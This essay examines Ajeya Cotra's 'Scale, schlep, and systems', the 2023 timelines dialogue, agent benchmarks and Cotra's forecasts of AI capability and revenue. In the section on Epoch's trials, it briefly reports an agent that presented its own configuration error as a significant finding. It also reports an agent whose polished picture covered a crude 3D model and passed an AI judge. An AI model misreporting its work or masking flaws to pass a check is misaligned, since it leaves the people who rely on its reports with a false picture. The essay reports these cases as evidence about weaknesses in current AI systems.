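# Ajeya Cotra's "Scale, schlep, and systems" and the delay between AI capability and economic impact

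## What the 2023 post says, and where the claim of delay comes from

"Scale, schlep, and systems" is an essay on why AI language models improved so quickly in the early 2020s and what would improve them next. Ajeya Cotra published it on 10 October 2023 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, with the journalist Kelsey Piper as co-drafter. Cotra and Piper trace the progress to larger training runs, which they call scale, and to the tedious work of turning a trained model into something people can use, which they call schlep. A month later, Cotra used the same terms to say that useful products and economic gains arrive well after the underlying ability does, a claim that is not in the essay.

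When she wrote the post, Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. She was known for a 2020 report on when "transformative AI" might arrive. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she told Filan (2021) that the term means software with as much impact as the industrial or agricultural revolution. She specified a tenfold speed-up in growth, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Scott Alexander later checked the report's inputs in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He found that Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but that she had put algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was actually 200%. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, now lists her as a member of its technical staff on its *Ajeya Cotra* page.

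By October 2023, language models had gone from a niche research topic to a mass product in under two years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million users by February 2023. In an August 2023 companion piece on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra and Piper showed how far forecasters had underestimated progress. GPT-3, released in 2020, scored 44% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across many academic and professional subjects. Skilled forecasters in a 2021 contest expected the top score to reach 57% by June 2022, but the best model got 68%. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, a little short of expert level. The same forecasters expected about 13% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and the actual result was 50%. Cotra therefore wrote the October essay believing that people kept guessing too low.

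### From bigger models to usable systems

In the essay, scale means training larger models on more data with more computation. Computation is measured in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Developers get more FLOPs by spending more on chips or by buying chips that do more per dollar. Cotra and Piper also count better architectures and training methods as scale, which get better performance from each operation.

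Their evidence that scale had mattered most is the GPT series, in which each model was bigger than the one before. GPT-2 scored an F-minus on college-level multiple-choice tests and GPT-4 a B-plus. This doesn't quite show that scale mattered most, because other things also changed between the two models. Cotra herself said a month later that each half-step in the series had probably taken hard work in many areas, including work done after the main training run.

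Schlep covers better prompts, built-in fact-checking, specialised datasets, tools such as web search, and much ordinary software engineering. The essay's main example is chain-of-thought prompting. A language model produces its answer word by word and cannot go back, which Cotra and Piper liken to taking an exam as a live television interview. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its reasoning first. It can then build on those intermediate steps, which improves its answers to mathematics and common-sense questions. The technique works only on sufficiently large models, and larger ones gain more from it, so Cotra and Piper expect scale and schlep to reinforce each other.

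"Scale, schlep, and systems" also counts fine-tuning as schlep. Fine-tuning is retraining a large model on a small amount of well-chosen data, such as people's ratings of its answers. Without it, a model given a question may continue with the sort of text that surrounds such questions on websites. Schlep therefore includes some training as well as product design, although a cheaper training method counts as scale.

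All this work produces a language model system, a usable product built from a language model and other parts. Cotra and Piper use the history of ChatGPT to argue that such systems are important. OpenAI had already offered InstructGPT, the same basic technology, to anyone who made an account on its "playground", a test page full of technical settings. Few people outside a small research community used it. ChatGPT hid the settings behind a chat box and reached 100 million users within two months. Cotra and Piper attribute the difference to presentation, user experience and marketing. One pair of products isn't enough to support a general theory, but the episode shows that a capability can be publicly available but little used until somebody packages it, and that it can then spread very quickly.

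"Scale, schlep, and systems" compares models to engines, and systems to cars, motorcycles and jet planes. Khan Academy's mathematics tutor would have been impossible without a good language model, but people still had to build the rest of the system.

Agents, which are systems that choose and take a series of actions towards a goal, get separate treatment. A language model alone is not an agent, but it can power one when combined with a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The best-known early example was Auto-GPT, which takes a goal from the user and then prompts itself over and over. Cotra and Piper call it not very good, and users complained that it kept doing more research instead of starting the task. Cotra and Piper expected schlep and scale to make such agents a lot better.

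Five of the essay's claims are definite enough to test, at least in part:

1. Scale had been by far the biggest factor in the improvement of language models up to 2023.
2. The dramatic gains from scale would continue for at least another couple of orders of magnitude, or roughly a further hundredfold increase.
3. GPT-4.5, which did not yet exist, would do much better than GPT-4 on most tests of world knowledge, practical reasoning, and mathematical and scientific problem-solving.
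4. Even if nobody trained a larger model than GPT-4 or made its design and training more efficient, language models would probably still bring major economic change over the next decade.
5. Through schlep alone, systems built on models of GPT-4's tier could be much more useful in five years than they were in 2023. That date, October 2028, has not yet come.

The fourth claim concerns a world in which developers stopped building better models. They didn't stop, so researchers can test it only indirectly, by holding a model fixed and varying the engineering around it. The fifth claim is only that major advances "wouldn't be surprising", so a disappointing 2028 would be only weak evidence against it.

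Cotra and Piper expect rapid improvement along many dimensions at once, and they doubt that the field as a whole will hit a dead end even if particular approaches do. They don't claim anywhere on this list that deployment must lag behind capability. The essay presents schlep as a second source of progress on top of scale, and so as a reason to expect more from AI sooner. A reader could still infer a delay from the word, since tedious work takes time, and the fourth claim does allow a decade for the economic change.

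### The November dialogue

The argument for delay comes from a written conversation between Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, published on 10 November 2023. Kokotajlo then worked at OpenAI, and Erdil at Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The moderator, Oliver Habryka, asked when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median answer was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

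The question concerns what AI could do, whether or not employers had adopted it. Cotra put about 25% on such replacements existing within three or four years, "regardless of whether we've rolled those drop-in replacements out everywhere". So the nine years between her median and Kokotajlo's do not measure how long adoption takes. In her forecast, Cotra used the slow arrival of products as evidence about how much work remained before the systems would be good enough.

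The lack of good products built on language models had surprised Cotra for several years. She said that in 2023 the products reached roughly the level she had naively pictured in 2021. Her explanation was that reality has a lot of detail and that making things work is a huge pain.

She also named two weaknesses in the models. The first was in-context learning, the ability to pick up something new from material in the prompt. GPT-3 could translate a sentence into French after seeing a couple of examples, but it already knew both languages and learned from the examples only that the task was translation. GPT-4 was better and could learn some new party games. Still, Cotra saw nothing like the human ability to run a company with a brain that evolved for hunting antelope. The second weakness was robustness, meaning steady behaviour on strange or hostile inputs. She was thinking of self-driving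 cars, whose vision systems had seemed good enough five or ten years earlier except in rare situations. Handling those situations then took bigger models and a great deal of tinkering.

Cotra didn't think either weakness was fatal. Developers could, for example, give an agent an external memory and have it write down the lessons of its own experience. But each workaround made her expect developers to need "more scale or more schlep" than Kokotajlo expected. She argued that any doubt of this kind pushes a four-year forecast later, because there is so little room to move it earlier. Erdil asked why the same reasoning didn't apply to a twenty-year forecast. She replied that history has many more examples of big, difficult, society-wide changes over twenty years than over four.

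Kokotajlo proposed a scenario that shows the difference. It runs from a better model in early 2024, through agents that millions of people treat as coworkers in late 2025, to superintelligence in late 2026. He asked what probability he, Cotra and Erdil would each give to artificial general intelligence by 2027 if the stages came true one by one. Kokotajlo started at 50%, Cotra at 20% and Erdil at 6%. Cotra's estimate then rose to 28%, 37%, 50%, 75% and 87%. She found the whole scenario plausible, and most of her doubt was about whether each stage would need more scale or schlep than Kokotajlo had allowed for.

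Kokotajlo partly agreed, saying he had been wrong to assume that at least one laboratory would eagerly take the fastest route. He thought this mistake justified adding a few years to his forecast, but not lengthening the whole forecast in proportion. He argued that people underestimate how long plans take because they imagine a series of steps and overlook the snags, whereas nobody halves the slope of a long-running trend to allow for snags. Erdil favoured lengthening the forecast in proportion, for AI as for anything else.

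Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed most sharply about what to infer from the slow arrival of AI products. Kokotajlo doubted that it would take ten years and a ten-thousandfold increase in training computation to get from GPT-4 to a system that could do an OpenAI engineer's work at ten times the speed. Cotra thought a gap of that size sounded about right, because since 2020 she had consistently been wrong about how well impressive laboratory results would turn into economic value. Kokotajlo replied that products had been slow because fixing faults and finding a market take time, not because the systems lacked the ability. He would bet that even if AI progress stopped that day, people would still build products worth many times more by 2030. He concluded that AI laboratories would be using AI engineers much sooner than the general economy would, and that by then AI could do much of the fault-fixing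 itself.

Cotra replied "I agree with this" to the conclusion about laboratories, but she did not say that her record of disappointment was no evidence about capability. She had argued earlier that a system that looked like an engineer would not deliver the full tenfold speed-up at first, because people would have to fit it into their workflows and then change those workflows around it. Erdil doubted that existing models could yield a hundredfold increase in value, and Kokotajlo conceded that a hundredfold might be the upper limit.

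Kokotajlo's bet is close to the fourth claim in Cotra's own October essay, so they agreed that GPT-4 had a good deal of unused value. They disagreed about whether unused value explained the whole shortfall. The product record up to 2023 couldn't settle this, because products would be lacking whether the model wasn't capable enough or nobody had built products with it. Cotra has since shortened her timelines, based on evidence that did not exist in 2023.

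### Three things that "delay" can mean

Deployment lag is the time between a model being able to do a task and that ability being widely used for economic gain. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander calls a similar interval the diffusion gap. His median forecast is that once AI can handle nine in ten knowledge-work jobs, it will take another four years to become clearly better than the greatest human geniuses in nine fields out of ten. He expects the diffusion gap to last longer than that. If he is right, the economy would still be absorbing the job-capable AI when the genius-beating AI arrived. But people also speak of delay when a model can't yet do the task, and evidence for one sort of delay is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

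Sometimes the model cannot do the task reliably. Erdil pictured AI that could pass for human in casual conversation but could not hold an ordinary job. Dwarkesh Patel similarly argues on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025) that large companies have not transformed their work with language models because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of them, not because management is stodgy. After spending over a hundred hours building small tools for jobs like tidying transcripts and picking clips, Patel expected progress to take longer. Strictly speaking, this is not deployment lag, because the models do not yet have the ability that would be deployed. If Patel is right, a better model should help even where nobody redesigns the product.

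In other cases the model can do the task, but nobody has built the system around it. The essay's example is InstructGPT before ChatGPT, and Kokotajlo explained the scarcity of products in 2023 the same way. A sign of this is that the same model succeeds once it has a better scaffold or interface. These cases are hard to separate from unreliability, because a checking step can make an erratic model dependable. Cotra deliberately leaves open which remedy is needed when she writes "more scale or more schlep".

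Delay can also occur when a system exists and works but organisations have not changed to use it. Erdil gave the purest example when Cotra asked whether perfect digital copies of a productive person would transform the economy. He said they eventually would, but probably after a few years and perhaps as long as a decade, because people wouldn't start using them immediately. Cotra also expected delays of this sort, from companies worried about their public image and from governments imposing rules. Evidence for this kind of delay would be workers finishing tasks faster with a tool while their firm's output barely changes, or a tool doing well in trials but few firms adopting it.

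## Experiments: what engineering adds to a model, and what agents can finish

When researchers hold a model fixed and vary the prompt, tools or scaffold, any improvement comes from schlep. They can also run several models in the same scaffold to see what a better model adds. Clean comparisons of either kind are fairly rare because developers tend to improve the model and the software around it together.

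### A small model that beat a large one

OpenAI ran one such experiment before ChatGPT existed. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to help teach GPT-3 to follow instructions. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them. The contractors then ranked competing answers from the model, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, they fine-tuned the first model again to produce answers that the second would score highly. They made the resulting model, InstructGPT, in three sizes.

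Raters preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to answers from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when the researchers put a few solved examples into GPT-3's prompt, so better prompting provided some of the same improvement as fine-tuning.

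The raters judged whether an answer did what the user wanted, on the kind of requests that OpenAI's customers sent, rather than how much the model knew. Fine-tuning at first made the model worse at some academic tests, including French-to-English translation, and the researchers had to mix in more of the original training to limit the damage. Schlep helped when it was aimed at what people were actually asking for. InstructGPT beat the researchers' baseline model in 73% of comparisons, while versions of GPT-3 that they fine-tuned on two public collections of academic tasks won fewer than 30%.

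### Compute-equivalent gain

Preference rates and mathematics scores are on different scales, so it is hard to tell whether a prompting trick improves a model more than a web browser does. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which developers would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement without it.

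For example, Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain for Toolformer, a model of about 6.7 billion parameters fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. Training the underlying model took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOPs, and the fine-tuning added roughly 10¹⁹, or about a thousandth as much. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, about 20 times as much as Toolformer. Since Toolformer beat GPT-3 rather than just matching it, they put the gain above 20. Toolformer barely improved on translation, even with a translation tool, so the gain there was about 1. The comparison with GPT-3 is imperfect because Toolformer's underlying model was not simply a smaller GPT-3.

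Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. InstructGPT's gain was above 3,900 at following instructions, but it had no gain on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues took all these results from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. A technique with a gain of 20 on one test is also much less useful than training the model with 20 times the computation, which would usually make it better at nearly everything.

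Some techniques improve a model without more training but require more computation each time someone uses it. LATS, a scaffold that explores many possible solutions and backs out of bad ones, let GPT-3.5 beat a simply prompted GPT-4 at short programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this gain was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 10 times, but that LATS used about 80 times as much computation per problem. So a fixed model did have a good deal of unused ability, as Cotra and Piper had claimed, though using it could require much more computation.

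### From the prompt into the training

Chain-of-thought prompting, Cotra and Piper's main example of schlep, has since become part of training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering, so users no longer had to ask. Reasoning training is hard to classify because it looks like both fine-tuning, which Cotra and Piper count as schlep, and a better training method, which they count as scale.

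The same problem complicates their prediction about GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. OpenAI's launch figures compared it with GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored 71% to GPT-4o's 54% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 37% to 9% on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. The prediction that it would do much better therefore looks right. But o3-mini, a far cheaper reasoning model, scored 80% on GPQA and 87% on AIME, so in mathematics at least, teaching a model to reason had raised scores much more than making a bigger one.

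The essay also imagined a model that could work for days on one question, writing notes to itself, and this now happens. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) describes how Anthropic's newest AI took 30 hours to produce a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes a research system, built on an unreleased Anthropic model, that took until the third day to prove a quantum computing conjecture that had been open since 2008.

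The idea of AI agents has done better than the specific projects that Cotra and Piper named. Auto-GPT's developers turned it into a platform where people build their own agents. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and much of its team in 2024 and licensed its technology. Imbue moved towards tools for programmers who use coding agents. The best-known coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, now come from the companies that train the models.

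### Whole pieces of paid work

A high test score doesn't show that an agent can finish a job somebody would pay for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 freelance projects, including floor plans, animations and data analyses. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected the projects, buying most of them from freelancers who had already done the work. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

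The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5%. By mid-2026 the top score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| Model or agent | Scaffold | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Computer-use: sees the screen and clicks | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | Command-line: types commands | 1.7% |
| Manus | Its own | 2.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
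| GPT-5.5 | Codex, with a critic | 6.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | Claude Code, with a critic | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | Claude Code, with a critic | 15.8% |

Only the two GPT-5 rows use the same model. One scaffold's success rate is double the other's, but that is about four successes against two on 240 projects, too few to conclude much. Still, GPT-5 did no better when it could operate ordinary software, which is at least suggestive. Mazeika and colleagues took this to mean that models couldn't yet make full use of a computer screen.

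In the 2026 tests, the model and the scaffold changed at the same time. Each agent now had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent, the critic, reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results but didn't report by how much. The best available measure of what the model added is the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, two Anthropic models tested in the same scaffold. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects. But it also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, because it costs more to run, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the model's effect.

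Artificial Analysis (2026) ran different models in the same scaffold on multi-step business tasks in fields such as human resources and customer service. Fable 5 completed 51% of the tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash 50% and GPT-5.5 47%. The large lead seen on freelance projects was almost absent here, but the cause is unclear because the two tests used different tasks and scaffolds.

The low scores on the Remote Labor Index show that AI systems can't yet do most of the jobs in it. Slow-moving companies can't explain the scores, because the agent has every file it needs, and Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to clients or belonging to a team. It is less clear how much of the failure comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. In the first round, 46% of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, with some overlap.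 A checking step in the scaffold might well catch an empty file, or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, but it is much less likely to turn a childish drawing into a professional one.

Zapier, which sells software for linking applications, built a test in which most of the integration work is already done. According to its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, each task gives the agent a small simulated company with its email, spreadsheets and customer records in place, and the score depends only on the data the agent leaves behind. The best result on human-resources tasks is 43%, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so connecting an agent to a company's systems evidently isn't enough to make it reliable.

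Epoch's researchers have tried to automate their own jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an early attempt, in which an agent had to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. It copied some of the text to one of them, then had serious trouble with the footnotes. In October 2026, Epoch gave six newer models 11 tasks from its daily work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work from an employee.

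Most of the mistakes were errors of judgment. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. A month later Epoch tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, likewise thinks the remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe. They are probably also harder to fix with a checking step.

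### Do better models need less engineering?

Cotra and Piper argued that scale and schlep should reinforce each other, much as a scratchpad helps a genius mathematician more than a six-year-old. The early evidence mostly supports them. Small models gained little from chain-of-thought prompting, and Davidson and colleagues report that small versions of GPT-3 also gained little from solved examples in the prompt.

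How well a checking step works also depends on the model doing the checking. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human judges and calibrated it on older models. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human judges had passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and untextured. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see this, but today's agents are weak at operating such software. A critic inside a scaffold presumably has the same weakness, and would improve with a better model.

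In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner instead expected agents to become something like remote colleagues, whom a company could drop into an existing job. Weaker models need a lot of work to fit into a business, so stronger ones might arrive before anyone had finished that work, and economic value could then jump.

Some of the schlep of 2023, such as prompting for step-by-step reasoning, has become unnecessary. Agents are also getting better at using software made for people, so programmers should need to build fewer special connections. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

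Both views can be right, because a new technique may help strong models most until developers build it into the training and move on to another, such as the critic. A direct test would run a weak and a strong model on the same tasks, each with both a plain and an elaborate scaffold. If the elaborate scaffold helped the strong model more than the weak one, scale and schlep would be complements; if it helped less, the stronger model would be replacing some of the engineering. The published Remote Labor Index scores don't include all four combinations.

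Hong and colleagues give a good reason to expect a jump within a single task. If work is 65% right, a person still has to find and fix each mistake, but at 100% they can hand the task over. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right first time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. But tasks reach this point at different times. Agents could make sound effects for a retro video game to a professional standard in 2025, while Fable 5 still couldn't produce an acceptable engagement ring design in 2026. Many small jumps spread over several years would look like a fairly smooth rise in the economy as a whole, unless one general improvement brought many tasks to this point at once.

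## Forecasts: Cotra's dated predictions and what happened

Since the 2023 dialogue, Cotra has made dated predictions about AI several times. They cover test scores, everyday tasks and company revenue separately, so they help show whether AI's usefulness has lagged behind its ability.

Around the turn of 2025, Cotra wrote in a review comment on the dialogue that her timelines had become much shorter, mainly because AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks lasting a few hours. In late 2023, agents could do tasks that take a person a few minutes, such as searching a file system or writing a short program. Cotra was then starting to fund new agent tests, with tasks that take an expert between 15 minutes and a few hours, and she expected agents to master them within two or three years. A year later, agents were already completing self-contained programming tasks that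 take experts several hours, and she now expected them to master the tests by early 2025.

Progress was slower than that guess. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best scores at the end of 2025 were 81% on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bugs in open-source software, and 82% on Cybench, which uses problems from cybersecurity competitions. Cotra had named both tests in her comment. Agents therefore came close to mastering them after about two years, near the short end of her original range.

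She also thought, with less confidence, that agents' new abilities were reaching real use with "only a moderate lag rather than a huge lag". Her evidence was that friends regularly gave agents jobs that would have taken the friends themselves between a few minutes and an hour. She still didn't use AI regularly in her own work.

Cotra had expected that, at about the time agents could do half-hour coding tasks, an agent would also be able to book flights, reserve restaurants and buy simple goods well enough that she would use it. Agents passed that point in coding, but no such product appeared. She told Kokotajlo that if she had seen both the assistant and the fast progress on tests, her timelines would have matched his. He had expected widely useful assistants only a year or two before superintelligence, so their absence didn't trouble him much. Even without the assistant, Cotra's median for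 AI able to do 99% of remote jobs fell from 13 years in *AI Timelines* to roughly six to eight.

### The debate with Narayanan

The missing assistant came up again in April 2025 in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk between Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. They disagreed about where an AI system can learn to be reliable. Narayanan thinks that an agent often has to learn to handle unusual situations inside real organisations doing real work. Collecting that experience takes time, and customers are reluctant to be test subjects. The limit matters most where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan found OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, more useful than any shopping agent because, he said, it doesn't take expensive actions in the world.

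Cotra thought developers might get round the limit by training on games, code and simulations, where data is easy to get. If the skills transferred well, an agent that would otherwise need 10 million examples of a lawyer's work might need only 10,000. She also thought models were still below human level at noticing their own errors and at learning from few examples, and that reliability might come quickly once those abilities improved. She rejected the idea that models were already excellent and needed only long, slow work to become dependable. In Epoch's trials of October 2026, the best agents mostly made errors of judgment, which fits her diagnosis fairly well but also means that eighteen months of further progress hadn't fixed the problem.

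Her main fear was that AI's effects would be "back-loaded". AI companies might apply their systems almost entirely to AI research and sell just enough products to keep investors interested. They wouldn't bother to make a great personal assistant now, because it would be much easier to build after the research had succeeded. The rest of the world would see little change for years and then a great deal at once. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believed much of the learning has to happen through deployment. He expected the effects outside the companies to unfold gradually over decades, whatever happened inside them.

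Cotra and Narayanan disagreed partly about which event to put a date on. Cotra granted that replacing the last human job would take a long time, since the most conservative adopters, in fields such as medicine and law, would delay it. She was asking when AI would first have a drastic effect, especially a harmful one, because regulation and customers' preferences don't restrain people who use AI illegitimately. Her concern could therefore hold even if Narayanan was right about the average firm.

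They did agree on some evidence that would be telling. Cotra asked what Narayanan would think if a small team built an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, but too slow and expensive to sell because it had to triple-check everything. He called this "super convincing", since he doesn't expect cost barriers to last. He had seen no sign that more computation alone could produce that reliability in 2025. A general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would also have changed his view a good deal. The slow agent is the better test because it separates what AI can do from what companies choose to sell. If Cotra's back-loaded future is coming, a shortage of good assistants on the market is only weak evidence about what AI can do.

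In an October 2025 interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Cotra described a future in which more of AI's impact comes earlier. She thought AI that beats the top human experts at any remote work would probably arrive in the early 2030s, and that weaker systems would already have spread and changed the world noticeably by then. She traced the wider argument about growth to two readings of history. Many economists point out that electricity, radio and computers all arrived without lifting growth in rich countries above its usual 2% a year. People who expect explosive growth point out that growth has sped up many times over the past 10,000 years, and argue that it could do so again once AI and robots can do all the work of making more AI and robots.

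### The forecasts for 2025

On 13 December 2024, Cotra answered a survey about where AI would be at the end of 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) counts 421 respondents, and Epoch AI reports that Cotra came third.

She later wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had guessed too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A week after she answered, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the top FrontierMath score from about 2% to 24%. The top score reached 41% by the end of 2025. The median respondent did well on most benchmarks but underestimated Cybench, forecasting 62% when the result was 82%.

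Cotra's revenue forecast, by contrast, was too low. Metaculus' *Total OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI annualized revenues 2025* (2024) covered the three companies' combined "publicly reported annualized revenues". Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Cotra forecast $17 billion, and the actual figure was about $30.5 billion.

The survey itself caused part of this miss. It gave respondents a starting figure of about $4.5 billion (Epoch AI has it as $4.7 billion), and Cotra thinks she simply multiplied that by the growth she expected. But the OpenAI part of the figure dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Her forecast can be reworked from there:

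- $17 billion ÷ $4.5 billion ≈ 3.8, the growth that Cotra expected.
- 3.8 × $6.4 billion ≈ $24 billion, the forecast that the same growth gives from the better baseline.
- $30.5 billion ÷ $6.4 billion ≈ 4.8, the actual growth.

On the corrected figures, Cotra's forecast was about a fifth too low, instead of nearly half. She wrote that she had "completely bombed" the question, which seems too harsh. Many other respondents were extrapolating from a doubling or tripling each year, which gives at most $19.2 billion even from the right baseline.

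In 2023, Cotra complained that impressive AI results kept failing to produce economic value. In 2025, test scores mostly fell short of her forecasts, while revenue exceeded them. This is some evidence against a very long lag, but it covers only one year, and she registered no clear forecasts in earlier years to compare it with. Fast revenue growth could also come from abilities that models had gained a year or two before, so on its own it doesn't establish how long the lag is.

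### The forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published new forecasts for the end of the year. For most of the numerical forecasts, she gave a median and a range from her 20th to her 80th percentile, so she expected the outcome to fall inside the range about 60% of the time.

One forecast concerned the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a software task an agent can handle. METR's researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, or estimate how long the experts would need, and then have an agent attempt the same tasks. The experts know the field but are new to the particular project. The time horizon is the task length at which the researchers estimate that the agent succeeds half the time. Task length is measured in expert time, so an agent with a 24-hour horizon may finish a 24-hour task much sooner.

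Cotra also forecast the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges scores on 37 benchmarks into one scale. Its units are abstract, but the top score had been rising by about 15.5 points a year.

| Measure | Level in January 2026 | Median for end of 2026 | 20th to 80th percentile | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | About 12 hours (February) |
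| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | None given | 174 (November) |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion | $100 billion without xAI (July) |

The forecasts close on 31 December 2026, so any scoring is provisional. But the index forecast was clearly too low, because the record has already passed it and can't go back down. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. The previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra, was 169, the same as Cotra's median for the end of December. The index has risen by 20 points, compared with the 15 she expected.

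Cotra's revenue forecast contains an arithmetic slip. She called $110 billion a roughly fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times $30.5 billion, and five times would be just over $150 billion. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July, and that Anthropic was earning around $65 billion in September. With xAI and several more months of growth included, the total has very probably passed Cotra's median, though it would have to grow enormously to exceed her range.

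Cotra abandoned her time-horizon forecast within two months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on 5 March, Cotra (2026) explained that she had started from the 2019–2025 trend, in which the horizon doubled slightly less than twice a year. That implied just under 20 hours by December, which she raised to 24 in case the recent trend was faster. Then, in February, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, only two and a half months after the release of Opus 4.5. She now guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if their horizon could still be measured.

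The time horizon is already hard to measure. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few very long tasks and agents can do most of the others. Of the 19 tasks that should take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. A rough extrapolation still supports Cotra's revision. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time in 2025 at about three and a half months. Ten more months at that rate would turn 12 hours into 87. The same growth would turn the two ends of the confidence interval into about 38 and 480 hours, so even the low end would almost reach the top of her January range.

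Cotra also doubts that the measure means much at such lengths. Several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, because each action depends on the last, but a team can split up a month-long project and may even need to. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing it. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

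### The party and the wedding

The January post also paired an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. Cotra thought there was about an 80% chance that AI would be able to do each easier task by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. In logistics, the easier task was to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including fixing a date, sending invitations, tracking the replies, and ordering food and decorations within a budget. The harder one was to organise a wedding for 100 guests, including finding a venue, corresponding with caterers and photographers, and keeping a seating chart.

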